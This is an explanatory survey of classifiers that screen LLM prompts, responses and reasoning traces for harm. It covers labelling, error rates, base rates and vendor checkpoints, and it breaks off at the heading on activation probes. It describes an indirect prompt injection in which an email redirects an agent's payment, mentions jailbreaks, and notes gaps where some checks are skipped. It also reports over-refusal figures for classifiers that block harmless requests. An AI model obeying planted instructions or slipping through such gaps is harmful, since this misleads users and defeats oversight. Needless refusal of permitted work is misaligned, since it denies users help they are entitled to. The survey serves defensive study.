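# Detecting harmful content in LLM prompts, responses and reasoning traces

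## What is being detected, and where a classifier can look

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants run on LLMs, and so do agents, which are programs that let the model operate other software, such as a mail client or a payment system. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but this training does not always work, so many also add a classifier, which is a separate model, or a small add-on to the original one, that scores text as harmful or harmless. The model being inspected is called the guarded model.

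What counts as harmful depends on a written policy, and policies differ, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which policy the labels follow. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier from Meta with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses 13, including misinformation and copyright violation, which are not on Meta's list. Llama Guard takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can give it a different list without retraining it.

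### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a print shop in her email and pay it if it matches the order. An input classifier, which sees only what goes into the guarded model, can check this user prompt before any work starts. In principle it can prevent everything that would follow, but only if the system waits for its result. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes a default in which the check runs alongside the model to save time. By the time the check fires, the model may already have processed text at the operator's expense or run tools. A blocking mode prevents both but adds a delay. In either mode, the check at this point has no access to the mailbox's contents and cannot be used to determine what the model will do with them.

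The agent now searches the mailbox, which adds the invoice to the model's input. A classifier on retrieved data can keep a suspicious document from the model, though it cannot undo the search. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* has a separate class of check for retrieved documents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses one checkpoint that can block any inbound data before it reaches the model, whether the data comes from the user, another agent, an outside tool server or a document store.

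Before it acts, the guarded model may write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that works through questions such as whether the amount matches and which account should receive the money. A classifier that reads the trace can find a bad plan before the model acts on it. Vendors' standard checkpoints mostly skip this stage. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four places to scan (user input, tool call, tool response, final output), and NVIDIA lists five types of check (input, retrieval, dialogue, execution, output), but neither list includes the reasoning trace.

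The tool call comes next, a structured order to pay a certain sum into a certain account. A classifier can read its exact arguments, and the system can cancel it before any money moves. According to AWS, guardrails around the model leave a gap here, because the arguments are set but nothing has verified them yet. The gap widens when several agents hand work to one another. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks in the company's toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. The guide therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For sensitive actions, it also advises a pause until a person or a policy approves. The tool checks cover only functions that the developer defines, so the toolkit's built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands,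 bypass them.

The answer is the last place a classifier can look. An output classifier sees only what the guarded model produces, and it can withhold or redact that text. In a plain chatbot, the harm would usually occur in the answer, so checking it just before delivery loses little. An agent may have done the damage several steps earlier, for example by making a payment, and blocking the answer won't undo that. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from a team at Anthropic, uses an output classifier that filters the response as it streams and an input classifier that also catches attempts to get around the output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which uses activation probes and exchange classifiers that judge the response together with the prompt.

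An activation probe is a small classifier, often a single weighted sum, that takes as input the guarded model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) rather than the text itself. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can run at any point from the first word of the prompt to the last word of the answer.

### A harmful user and a planted instruction

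The payment agent can go wrong for two unrelated reasons. Its user may want something harmful, such as a forged invoice. Or the user may be honest, but the invoice email may contain a stranger's instruction to pay into a different account.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injections by who the attacker is. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. This category includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants a command, called an injected instruction, in a resource they control and the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need to interact with the model directly. NIST attributes this weakness to LLMs receiving data and instructions through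 the same channel, and compares it with the flaw behind decades of database attacks, in which text typed into a form could run as a command.

A forged invoice is harmful whoever requests it, but an injected instruction is an attack because of who wrote it. If the office worker had typed "Pay into this account instead", the agent ought to obey. Nothing in that sentence matches what a classifier for violence, hate or weapons looks for, and even a classifier built for injections has to be given information about which part of the input came from the user and which from the mailbox. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for adversarial inputs, accordingly treats user attacks and document attacks as separate risks. It scans for user attacks at the user-input point, and for document attacks at both the user-input and tool-response points. A planted instruction can also be present without succeeding,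 because the model may not act on it.

In user prompts, too, disguise and harmful aim are separate properties. Many harmful requests are worded plainly, and people also put harmless requests into elaborate role-play. Rao and colleagues generated thousands of these harmless role-play prompts for their training data and labelled them "harmless". A detector of jailbreak-style wording and a detector of harmful requests will disagree on both groups, and both can be correct because they detect different properties.

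### Three labels for one conversation

Researchers who build these classifiers commonly label a conversation by whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied rather than refused, and whether the response is harmful. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes these labels as a triple, *y* = (*y*<sub>REQ</sub>, *y*<sub>COMP</sub>, *y*<sub>RESP</sub>), in which each entry is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

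The labels are related in practice, since most harmful responses follow harmful requests, but no single label determines the others. In the four invented exchanges below, each row differs from the one above it in exactly one label.

| Request | Reply | Request label | Completion label | Response label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet to trick neighbours into eating a poisonous mushroom | The model declines | harmful | refusal | harmless |
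| The same | The model agrees, but muddles the species and describes an edible mushroom correctly | harmful | compliance | harmless |
| The same | The model writes a leaflet that recommends the poisonous mushroom | harmful | compliance | harmful |
| A leaflet on mushrooms that are safe to eat | By mistake, the model writes the same leaflet as in the row above | harmless | compliance | harmful |

The last row is the only case that a check on prompts cannot catch. In the second row, the response contains nothing dangerous, but an operator may still want to know that the user made the request.

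Refusal needs its own label because developers also want to count the harmless requests that a model turns away. Rao and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. A lecture on violence and the right command are both harmless responses, so the response label cannot distinguish the mistake from the correct answer. Rao and colleagues also tested how badly harm labels substitute for refusal labels by running classifiers that judge only harm on a benchmark derived from a test of over-cautious models. They counted every harmful response as compliance and every harmless one as refusal. The best classifier, Llama Guard 2, reached an F1 (a combined accuracy score, defined below) of 64.1 out of 100 at spotting refusals, against 98.1 for GPT-4 when prompted to detect refusal directly. On the harmful prompts alone, where the substitution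 has a better chance of working, the figures were 85.0 and 95.4.

Annotators agree more about whether a response is a refusal than about whether a prompt or response is harmful. Three annotators judged each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the WildGuard test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses. Deciding whether text is harmful takes judgement, while refusal is nearly a matter of fact. When annotators agree only moderately, some apparent classifier errors on a benchmark will be disagreements about the label.

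### From a score to an error rate

Most classifiers produce a score before a verdict. Llama Guard, for instance, is a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan and colleagues take the score from the probability of that first word. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. Microsoft offers a similar choice based on severity. Its "low" setting flags content of low severity and above, while its "high" setting flags only the most severe. Microsoft's customers can also choose to have flagged content noted but not blocked, though this option is available only for models and not yet for agents.

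Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. This share, 5%, is called the base rate. At a given threshold, a classifier flags 40 of the 50 harmful prompts and 38 of the 950 harmless ones.

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 40/50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 38/950, or 4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 40/78, or 51%.
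- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.625 here. (Papers often multiply it by 100.)

The first row of the next table repeats these counts, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

| Case | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 80% | 4% | 51% | 0.625 |
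| Higher threshold | 25 of 50 | 9 of 950 | 50% | 0.9% | 74% | 0.595 |
| Original threshold, half of all items harmful | 400 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 80% | 4% | 95% | 0.870 |
| Original threshold, one item in 1,000 harmful | 80 of 100 | 3,996 of 99,900 | 80% | 4% | 2% | 0.038 |

The higher threshold hardly changes F1, but the classifier now misses half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags a quarter as many innocent users. An operator would regard these as two very different settings, so Na argues for a measure closer to deployment, which is recall at the threshold that gives a small false-positive rate the service can tolerate, such as 1%.

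The last two rows show the effect of the base rate. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on how the classifier treats each kind of item, so changing only the mix of harmful and harmless items affects precision and F1 but not these two rates. Benchmarks tend to contain a large share of harmful items; one of the tests in *WildGuard* uses 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. F1 on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't show how many flags will be false alarms on a service where harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 98 of every 100 flags from the same classifier could be false alarms, even with the same recall.

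### Whose reasoning?

Some classifiers write out their reasoning, called a rationale, before they give a verdict. A rationale is easy to mistake for the reasoning trace of the model being guarded, because both are step-by-step prose and authors use the same words for both. The sample check in OpenAI's *Guardrails* returns a yes-or-no verdict and a field named "reasoning", which holds a rationale. Na trains classifiers with and without rationales and calls this text a "reasoning trace", but the classifier writes it, and the experiment does not use a guarded model's reasoning.

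The difference is that a classifier's rationale adds no new evidence, because the classifier generates it from text it already has. Na writes this as *I*(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = 0, which means that, given the input *X*, the rationale *R* carries no further information about the correct verdict *Y*. A rationale could still help by making the verdict easier to compute, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

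A reasoning trace comes from another model, and its value depends on what the classifier is trying to label. For judging whether the user's request is harmful, the trace is much like a rationale. The classifier can already read the request, so the trace can at most help a weaker classifier understand it. For predicting what the guarded model is about to do, the trace can be new evidence. Two runs on the same prompt may end in actions that the prompt alone can't distinguish. The trace may show which action is coming if it reflects what drives the action, but this is not guaranteed.

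So evidence about whether writing rationales improves a classifier doesn't show whether reading the guarded model's trace helps, or vice versa. Probes are easy to confuse in a similar way. Na also fits a linear probe to the classifier's internal states to learn when the classifier settles on its verdict, whereas an activation probe, as defined above, reads the guarded model.

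## Why prompts and responses are scored separately

Labeling prompts and responses separately is a fairly recent practice. In 2023, anyone who wanted to filter a chatbot would naturally have started with a tool built to moderate online comments and posts. Inan and colleagues, who released Llama Guard that December, objected that none of the available tools distinguished the risk in what a user writes from the risk in what a model writes. They argued that users mostly ask for information and help, while models mostly provide it.

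### From one moderation task to three labels

Llama Guard is a single model with two versions of its instructions, one for judging the user's messages and one for judging the LLM's responses. Inan and colleagues say they were the first to treat these as separate moderation tasks. To train the classifier, they took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labeled all 13,997 pairs, giving the prompt and the response each a verdict and a category.

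Rao and colleagues added refusal as a separate label in 2024. More than half of their 86,759 training items are prompts with no response, so these items can only be used to train the classifier to judge prompts. Their classifier, WildGuard, judges prompt harm, response harm and refusal in one pass. Its average F1 on public tests of prompt harm was 86.1, compared with 86.0 for a version trained on that task alone. On public tests of response harm, the joint version scored 82.4 and the single-task version 76.4. One model can therefore do all the tasks, as long as each task has its own label and score.

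Later developers kept the division and added labels that apply to only one side. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that judges either the user's latest message or the model's reply. It reports refusal only for replies, and its "jailbreak" category applies only to inputs. Users can attempt to override a model's instructions in a prompt, while a reply is harmful or harmless because of its own content.

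The same judgement can call for opposite verdicts on a prompt and a response. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test covering Southeast Asian languages and cultural topics. Their annotators often disagreed, for example about whether criticism of the Thai royal family is safe. Texts without a clear majority got a third label, "sensitive". The classifiers they tested could only answer safe or harmful, so the team counted sensitive prompts as safe, because the model can still answer them carefully, and sensitive responses as harmful.

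### How well a prompt predicts its response

Scoring prompts and responses separately would add little if harmful prompts reliably produced harmful responses. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, measured how often they do. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 short prompts to cover four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). Each prompt went to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with content filtering switched off and no system prompt. Annotators then labelled prompts and responses independently, using the same severity scale for all four categories. Two people separately labelled 571 of the prompt-response pairs and settled their disagreements with two more reviewers. One of the original annotators then used the resulting guidance to label the remaining pairs.

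Hu and colleagues compared the highest severity in each prompt with the highest severity in its response. The response was less severe in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36%, and more severe in 3.2%. Based on their counts, most of the equally severe pairs were safe prompts with safe responses, so the 36% is not the share of pairs in which a harmful prompt got an equally harmful response.

| Prompt | Response less severe | Equally severe | More severe | Total |
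|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 763 | 83 | 8 | 854 |
| Safe | not possible | 364 | 32 | 396 |
| All | 763 | 447 | 40 | 1,250 |

Suppose an operator reviews a response only if its prompt was labeled harmful. The operator would review 854 responses and find 109 harmful ones, a precision of 0.128. The whole set contains 141 harmful responses, so recall is 0.773, and the operator would miss the 32 that followed safe prompts. Because people labeled the prompts, this is roughly what an input classifier would achieve if it made no mistakes. It is only slightly better than picking 854 responses at random, which would give an expected precision of 0.113, the share of all responses that were harmful, and an expected recall of 0.683.

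Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 were low severity and three were medium. All seven high-severity responses followed harmful prompts, so the trigger would have caught them, but seven cases are too few to support a general rule.

It is also debatable how many of the 32 an operator would want to stop. Hu and colleagues call the typical case unsolicited elaboration, in which the model adds harmful detail nobody requested. In their example, the prompt was a statement that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model agreed and explained how it crushed the victim's fingers, and annotators rated the answer medium for violence. Many operators would consider that an acceptable explanation of history. In the other eight escalations, the prompt was already harmful and the model answered on topic in more severe terms. One user mentioned an interest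 in bondage equipment, and the model's safety advice for each item moved the rating from medium to high, because the scale treats detailed instruction as more severe even when it concerns safety.

How closely the response follows the prompt varies by category. About a quarter of sexual prompts (47 of 189) drew a sexual response, compared with 7% to 11% in the other three categories. Of the violent responses, 42% followed a prompt that contained no violence, while 19% of sexual responses followed a prompt that contained no sexual content.

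Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the labels in a larger dataset. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, they sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used an LLM to label the 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa but for two raters, was 0.06, barely better than chance. About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. As Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, these figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because in two of their four prompt sources "malicious" means that the text contains a prompt injection, not that it asks for something harmful.

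Their totals imply that around 96% of the harmful responses came from prompts labelled malicious, compared with 77% in Microsoft's data. The definitions probably explain much of the difference. Mishra and colleagues call a response harmful if it complies with a malicious intent, which a harmless prompt seldom has. Microsoft's annotators rated the content of the response regardless of the user's intent, so an innocent question could lead to a harmful label. How much a response label adds to a prompt label depends partly on which definition an operator uses.

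The response label also depends on which model is being guarded, so the prompt alone does not determine it. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models. For 159 of these prompts, only one model responded harmfully, and for 18, all seven did. In a similar comparison by Hu and colleagues, with 600 public prompts and six models, the share of harmful responses ranged from 8.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 20.2% for grok-4. However, GPT-5 assigned those labels, and it labels responses poorly enough, as described below, that the exact rates are not very reliable.

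Every conversation in Microsoft's main dataset is in English and consists of one prompt and one response, so the dataset cannot show harm that builds up over several turns. Annotators wrote the prompts to fill severity levels, not to resemble what users type, and each prompt went to only one model. In ordinary traffic, safe prompts would be far more common and could account for a larger share of the harmful responses. They would probably also lead to harmful responses less often than in this dataset, where even a "safe" prompt might be about torture. The figures 0.128 and 0.773 therefore describe this dataset and should not be applied to a live service. Hu and colleagues did not test a deployed filter, and they leave a direct comparison of prompt-only filtering with filtering that also reads responses to future work.

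### How a low base rate cuts precision

The same study shows that a classifier's score on prompts is a poor predictor of its score on responses. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the public definitions behind Microsoft's severity scale and had it grade prompts and responses that people had already labelled. GPT-5 judged each text in all four categories, making 5,000 decisions on prompts and 5,000 on responses. Its precision was 0.820 on prompts but 0.231 on responses, and its recall fell from 0.917 to 0.479.

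Precision falls from 0.820 on prompts to 0.231 on responses, but annotators marked 854 of the prompt decisions as harmful (17.1%) and only 146 of the response decisions (2.9%). Comparing the false-positive rates, which the base rate does not affect, helps show how much of the fall comes from this difference.

For prompts, a recall of 0.917 means that GPT-5 correctly flagged about 783 of the 854 harmful cases. With a precision of 0.820, it must have raised about 955 flags, of which about 172 were false. The other 4,146 cases were harmless, so it wrongly flagged about 4.1% of them. For responses, GPT-5 correctly flagged 70 of the 146 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 233 of the 4,854 harmless ones, or 4.8%. On harmless text, it did almost as well on responses as on prompts.

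Precision follows from three quantities. If π is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The table starts from the prompt figures and replaces them with the response figures one at a time.

| Step | Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, as measured | 17.1% | 0.917 | 4.1% | 0.82 |
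| Change the base rate only | 2.9% | 0.917 | 4.1% | 0.40 |
| Then lower the recall | 2.9% | 0.479 | 4.1% | 0.26 |
| Then raise the false-positive rate | 2.9% | 0.479 | 4.8% | 0.23 |

The difference in base rate alone would halve precision, to about 0.40, even if GPT-5 judged responses exactly as well as prompts. Lower recall explains most of the remaining drop, regardless of the order in which the changes are applied. Raising the false-positive rate first takes precision from 0.40 to 0.36, and lowering recall then takes it to 0.23.

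Roughly three of every four flags on responses were false, and the operator has to deal with them even though the cause is arithmetic. The breakdown matters when deciding what to fix. A developer who saw only the two precision figures might spend months training the classifier not to flag harmless responses, which it already handled nearly as well as harmless prompts, and overlook the harmful responses it was missing.

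GPT-5 did miss a larger share of harmful responses than of harmful prompts, but part of this drop in recall may be because the harmful responses were less severe. Low-severity cases made up 28% of the harmful labels on prompts but 68% of those on responses. Models had already removed most of the blatant harm by refusing or softening their answers, and what remained was close to the line between safe and unsafe. A classifier could therefore recognise severe harm equally well in prompts and responses and still have lower recall on responses.

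Llama Guard's original results are a rough check on this account. In Inan and colleagues' data, 48% of prompts and 53% of responses were unsafe, because the model that wrote the responses often cooperated with unsafe prompts. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on responses. With similar base rates, there was almost no gap between the two tasks. But this was a different classifier, and its test pairs came from the same collection as its training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

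Developers can account for a low base rate during training. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for Taiwanese content, trained on data in which 7.2% of items were unsafe. The classifier had higher precision and a lower false-positive rate than a version trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, but slightly lower recall.

### The mistakes GPT-5 made on responses

GPT-5 made 329 errors on the 5,000 response decisions: 233 false positives, 76 false negatives, and 20 cases where it recognised the harm but chose the wrong severity. To find out why, Hu and colleagues had two LLMs assign each error to one of seven patterns, with a third LLM to settle disagreements. The first two agreed on 81% of the errors. These categories are models' descriptions of the errors, so they are weaker evidence about the causes than a controlled test would be.

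Two patterns account for about nine in ten errors. In one, with 143 cases, GPT-5 flagged harmless text because it contained alarming words. Some of these texts were refusals or offers of crisis support. A refusal to discuss a weapon may have to name it, and an offer of support to a distressed user may have to mention suicide. Prompts rarely pose this difficulty because they have much less room for context that changes the meaning of a word. Their median length was 21 tokens (short fragments of text), compared with 221 for responses.

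The other large group, 155 errors, involved educational or explanatory framing, a category that also includes medical, historical and fictional text. GPT-5 flagged 89 harmless texts of this kind and missed 63 harmful ones, which were most of the 76 harmful cases it missed in total. Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the classifier has to judge the framing more accurately.

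The mistakes also differed by category, with violence producing 118 of the 233 false positives and sexual content producing 34 of the 76 false negatives. The LLMs did not choose harmful sentences being missed in long, mostly harmless answers as the main explanation for any error.

Hu and colleagues also added labelled examples from their own data to GPT-5's instructions. Averaged over three sets of examples, F1 on responses rose from 0.312 to 0.345 when the examples were prompts, and to 0.320 when they were responses. The same additions made DeepSeek V3.1, the other classifier they tested, slightly worse. A few examples were evidently not enough to bring performance on responses close to performance on prompts.

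### What a pooled score hides

In Microsoft's figures, a single score for all 10,000 of GPT-5's decisions would cover 1,000 harmful labels, of which 854 belong to prompts.

| GPT-5's decisions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.820 | 0.917 | 0.866 |
| Responses | 0.231 | 0.479 | 0.312 |
| Both together | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

A reader could not tell from the overall recall of 85% that the classifier missed more than half of the harmful responses, because most of the harmful labels belong to prompts. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse summary. GPT-5's accuracy was higher on responses (0.934) than on prompts (0.918), but a program that called every response safe would have scored 0.971 on responses.

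Giving prompts and responses equal weight avoids this domination but creates another problem. The Qwen Team's report gives average F1 scores on separate sets of English benchmarks for prompts and for responses. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an open classifier, scores 87.0 on prompts and 74.0 on responses. NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B scores 82.9 and 78.1. The mean of the two averages is the same for both, 80.5, yet PolyGuard is clearly the better choice for screening prompts and NemoGuard for screening responses. Tasawong and colleagues' results contain an outright reversal: GPT-4o beats Llama Guard 3 (the 8B version) on prompts, by 84.9 to 80.2, but loses to it on responses, by 76.2 to 77.7. (These are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100.)

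Some headline scores leave out one of the tasks entirely. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks classifiers by an average F1 that it calls overall detection quality. According to its methodology, the test covered 7,232 prompts and no responses, although one of its three datasets, WildGuardTest, includes separately labeled responses. The ranking may be a good guide to input classifiers, but a buyer looking for an output classifier could easily assume it applies to those too.

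That average also combines datasets with very different base rates. ToxicChat's prompts come from real users of a public chatbot, and about 7% of them are toxic. In XSTest, a set of 450 prompts written to expose over-cautious behaviour, 44% are unsafe. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on both would have an F1 of about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of safe content that each classifier lets through, which shows whether a classifier's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

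*TRACE* (2026) reports separate miss and false-alarm rates for 18 classifiers on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, a good balance by the standards of the test. Under one type of attack, however, its F1 was 29.9 on final responses and 15.3 on reasoning traces. F1 depends on the base rate, so these scores cannot be compared directly with the error rates on prompts, but they are so low that the classifier should not be judged by its prompt results alone.

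### Why harm labels cannot stand in for refusal

Operators also need to know whether a response is useful, which the severity labels for the prompt and response don't show. Hu and colleagues' 763 reductions include flat refusals, partial refusals and helpful answers that avoided the harm, all of which can have the same severity. Annotators therefore also scored each response's relevance from 1 to 3. When one prompt asked how to write an article about executing a mass shooting, GPT-4 replied that it could not assist. The reply was safe, but it scored only 1 because it neither explained the refusal nor offered an alternative, such as advice on responsible reporting.

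The relevance score is useful, but it isn't a refusal label either. A full answer scores 3, and so does a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative. About 90% of the responses scored 3, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were refusals.

When Rao and colleagues defined refusal for their annotators, they had to decide how to label responses that mix refusal and compliance. If a user makes several requests, only one of them harmful, and the model declines that one but does the rest, they count the response as a refusal, even though most of the text is help. If a model opens with a refusal and then complies, they count the response as compliance. An apology or useful content is not a reliable sign of whether the model refused in these cases.

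The refusal label matters most when an operator wants to know how often a filter blocks harmless requests. A filter that replaced every answer with a refusal would score perfectly on response harm. To account for this, Rao and colleagues placed several classifiers around Tulu 2, an open chat model, and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. They measured both how often the system complied with the harmful prompts and how often it refused the harmless ones.

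| Filter around Tulu 2 | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive setting | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

Aegis-Guard ranks second in this table if judged only by how much harmful compliance it prevents. But it also refused about one harmless request in six, a drawback that only the refusal label shows.

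## Classifiers that read the input

An input classifier decides from the prompt alone whether the guarded model should answer. Most current ones are language models, following the example of Llama Guard, the Meta classifier described above. Inan and colleagues built it by retraining a general model with 7 billion parameters for this task.

### From prompt to verdict

For each check, the system inserts the user's prompt into a fixed template, which Inan and colleagues describe as having four parts: an instruction that says whose messages to judge, the policy as a numbered list of categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The classifier is a language model, so it answers by predicting the next word, which the format requires to be "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", the classifier lists the violated categories on a second line.

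The operator can instead apply a threshold to the probability of "unsafe". A prompt with a probability of 0.3 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.2. In a blocking setup, the guarded model starts answering only after the prompt passes.

A policy in the template is useful only if the classifier reads it. A model that sees the same six categories throughout training could memorise them and ignore the list. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues varied the list between examples. They sometimes deleted categories that the text did not violate, and sometimes deleted every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The same request for a weapon could be unsafe under one list and safe under another, so the classifier had to use the list to label both correctly.

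*ReGA* (2025) describes a detector that scores prompts by how safe they look, and suggests setting the threshold at the lowest score of any safe prompt in the training data. This produces no false alarms on that data, but one oddly worded safe prompt could lower the threshold far enough to let many harmful prompts through.

### What an early decision saves

A language model reads a prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass for each token. A classifier that outputs a one-word verdict needs little more than the reading pass, so blocking a prompt before the model answers avoids most of the computation. The user also sees none of the answer, whereas a check on an answer that is already streaming may let some of it through before it detects a problem.

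Screening prompts saves the cost of generating an answer only when a prompt is blocked, but the classifier has to run on every prompt. On a service that blocks 1% of prompts, the classifier would have to cost less than 1% as much as an average answer to save money. Where most users are honest, preventing exposure is usually the better reason to screen prompts. Small classifiers are attractive because they add little cost and delay.

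Long prompts take more compute to classify. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes two open-weight input classifiers from the company Astroware AI, recommends splitting a long input into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. At one suggested setting, an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes through the classifier. Checking more windows also makes a false alarm more likely. If each window of a harmless document had an independent 4.3% chance of a false flag, four windows would give the document a 16% chance. Windows from one document are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but it would still tend to grow with length.

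### Teaching the boundary within a topic

If the word "malware" appears only in harmful training prompts, a classifier will learn to block the word, even when a security analyst uses it for legitimate work. HaloGuard's developers included both harmful and harmless examples for each topic in the training data to try to prevent this.

They started from a written policy, which they call a constitution, with 29 files on harmful topics and 17 on ordinary ones. Together, the files cover 2,940 subcategories. Each file on a harmful topic specifies what to block and which related uses to allow. The entry for committing arson, for instance, lists words that arsonists and investigators share, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". It also lists the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, including forensic work and fire-science teaching.

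Language models then generated harmful and harmless prompts. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. An invented example is the pair "How do I burn down my shop so that investigators find no accelerant?" and "How do investigators find accelerant in a burned-down shop?" The developers also put the same role-play frames, code blocks and other wrappers around both kinds of prompt, so that a classifier could not infer the label from the wrapper alone.

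Of the roughly 1.26 million prompts in the dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests. The two harmless groups address different mistakes. Prompts close to a harmful topic address cases where a classifier blocks a harmless request because the subject is sensitive, such as a historian's question about terrorism. Everyday requests address cases where it blocks something like a shopping list because the formatting is unusual, which examples about sensitive subjects would do little to address.

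Such a classifier can easily learn a false sign of harm. An early version treated non-Latin script as one because the developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too, across 46 languages, but the results below show that this only partly fixed the problem.

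### HaloGuard's results on prompts

The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks. The best of the other open classifiers in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0 with about nine times as many parameters. HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Some of its lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark data. The larger version beat its rivals by the most on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and the developers had borrowed phrasing from the training portions of both datasets, though they excluded the test portions.

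The larger version, with 4 billion parameters, averaged about 92. The developers give two sets of error rates for it: 3.5% false alarms and 9.6% misses in one, and 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses in the other. So it is unclear whether the extra size mainly reduced false alarms or misses.

The developers also re-examined 1,420 of the errors and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses. One benchmark labels "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting these labels would cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the developers judged the labels by their own policy, and an operator with a stricter policy might agree with the benchmark's labels. Labelling errors accounted for far fewer of the false alarms, only 3% of those the developers examined.

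False alarms rise sharply in a separate multilingual evaluation.

| Language group | False-positive rate, 0.8B | False-positive rate, 4B | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
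| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |

A filter that blocks two-thirds of harmless prompts in Indic languages is unusable for those languages, even if it misses few harmful ones. The developers attribute the problem to limited training data for these languages, which is plausible because a model five times larger is weak on the same two language groups. The English row gives a rate of 22.1%, which is puzzling because the developers' commentary compares the other languages with an English rate of 4.3%, the figure from the seven benchmarks. If 22.1% is right, this test produces many false alarms even without translation, and only the Southeast Asian and Indic groups are clearly worse than English.

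Each of HaloGuard's 75 output labels has its own adjustable threshold, so operators can favour recall for chemical weapons and tolerate more misses in a category such as legal advice, where most questions are legitimate.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

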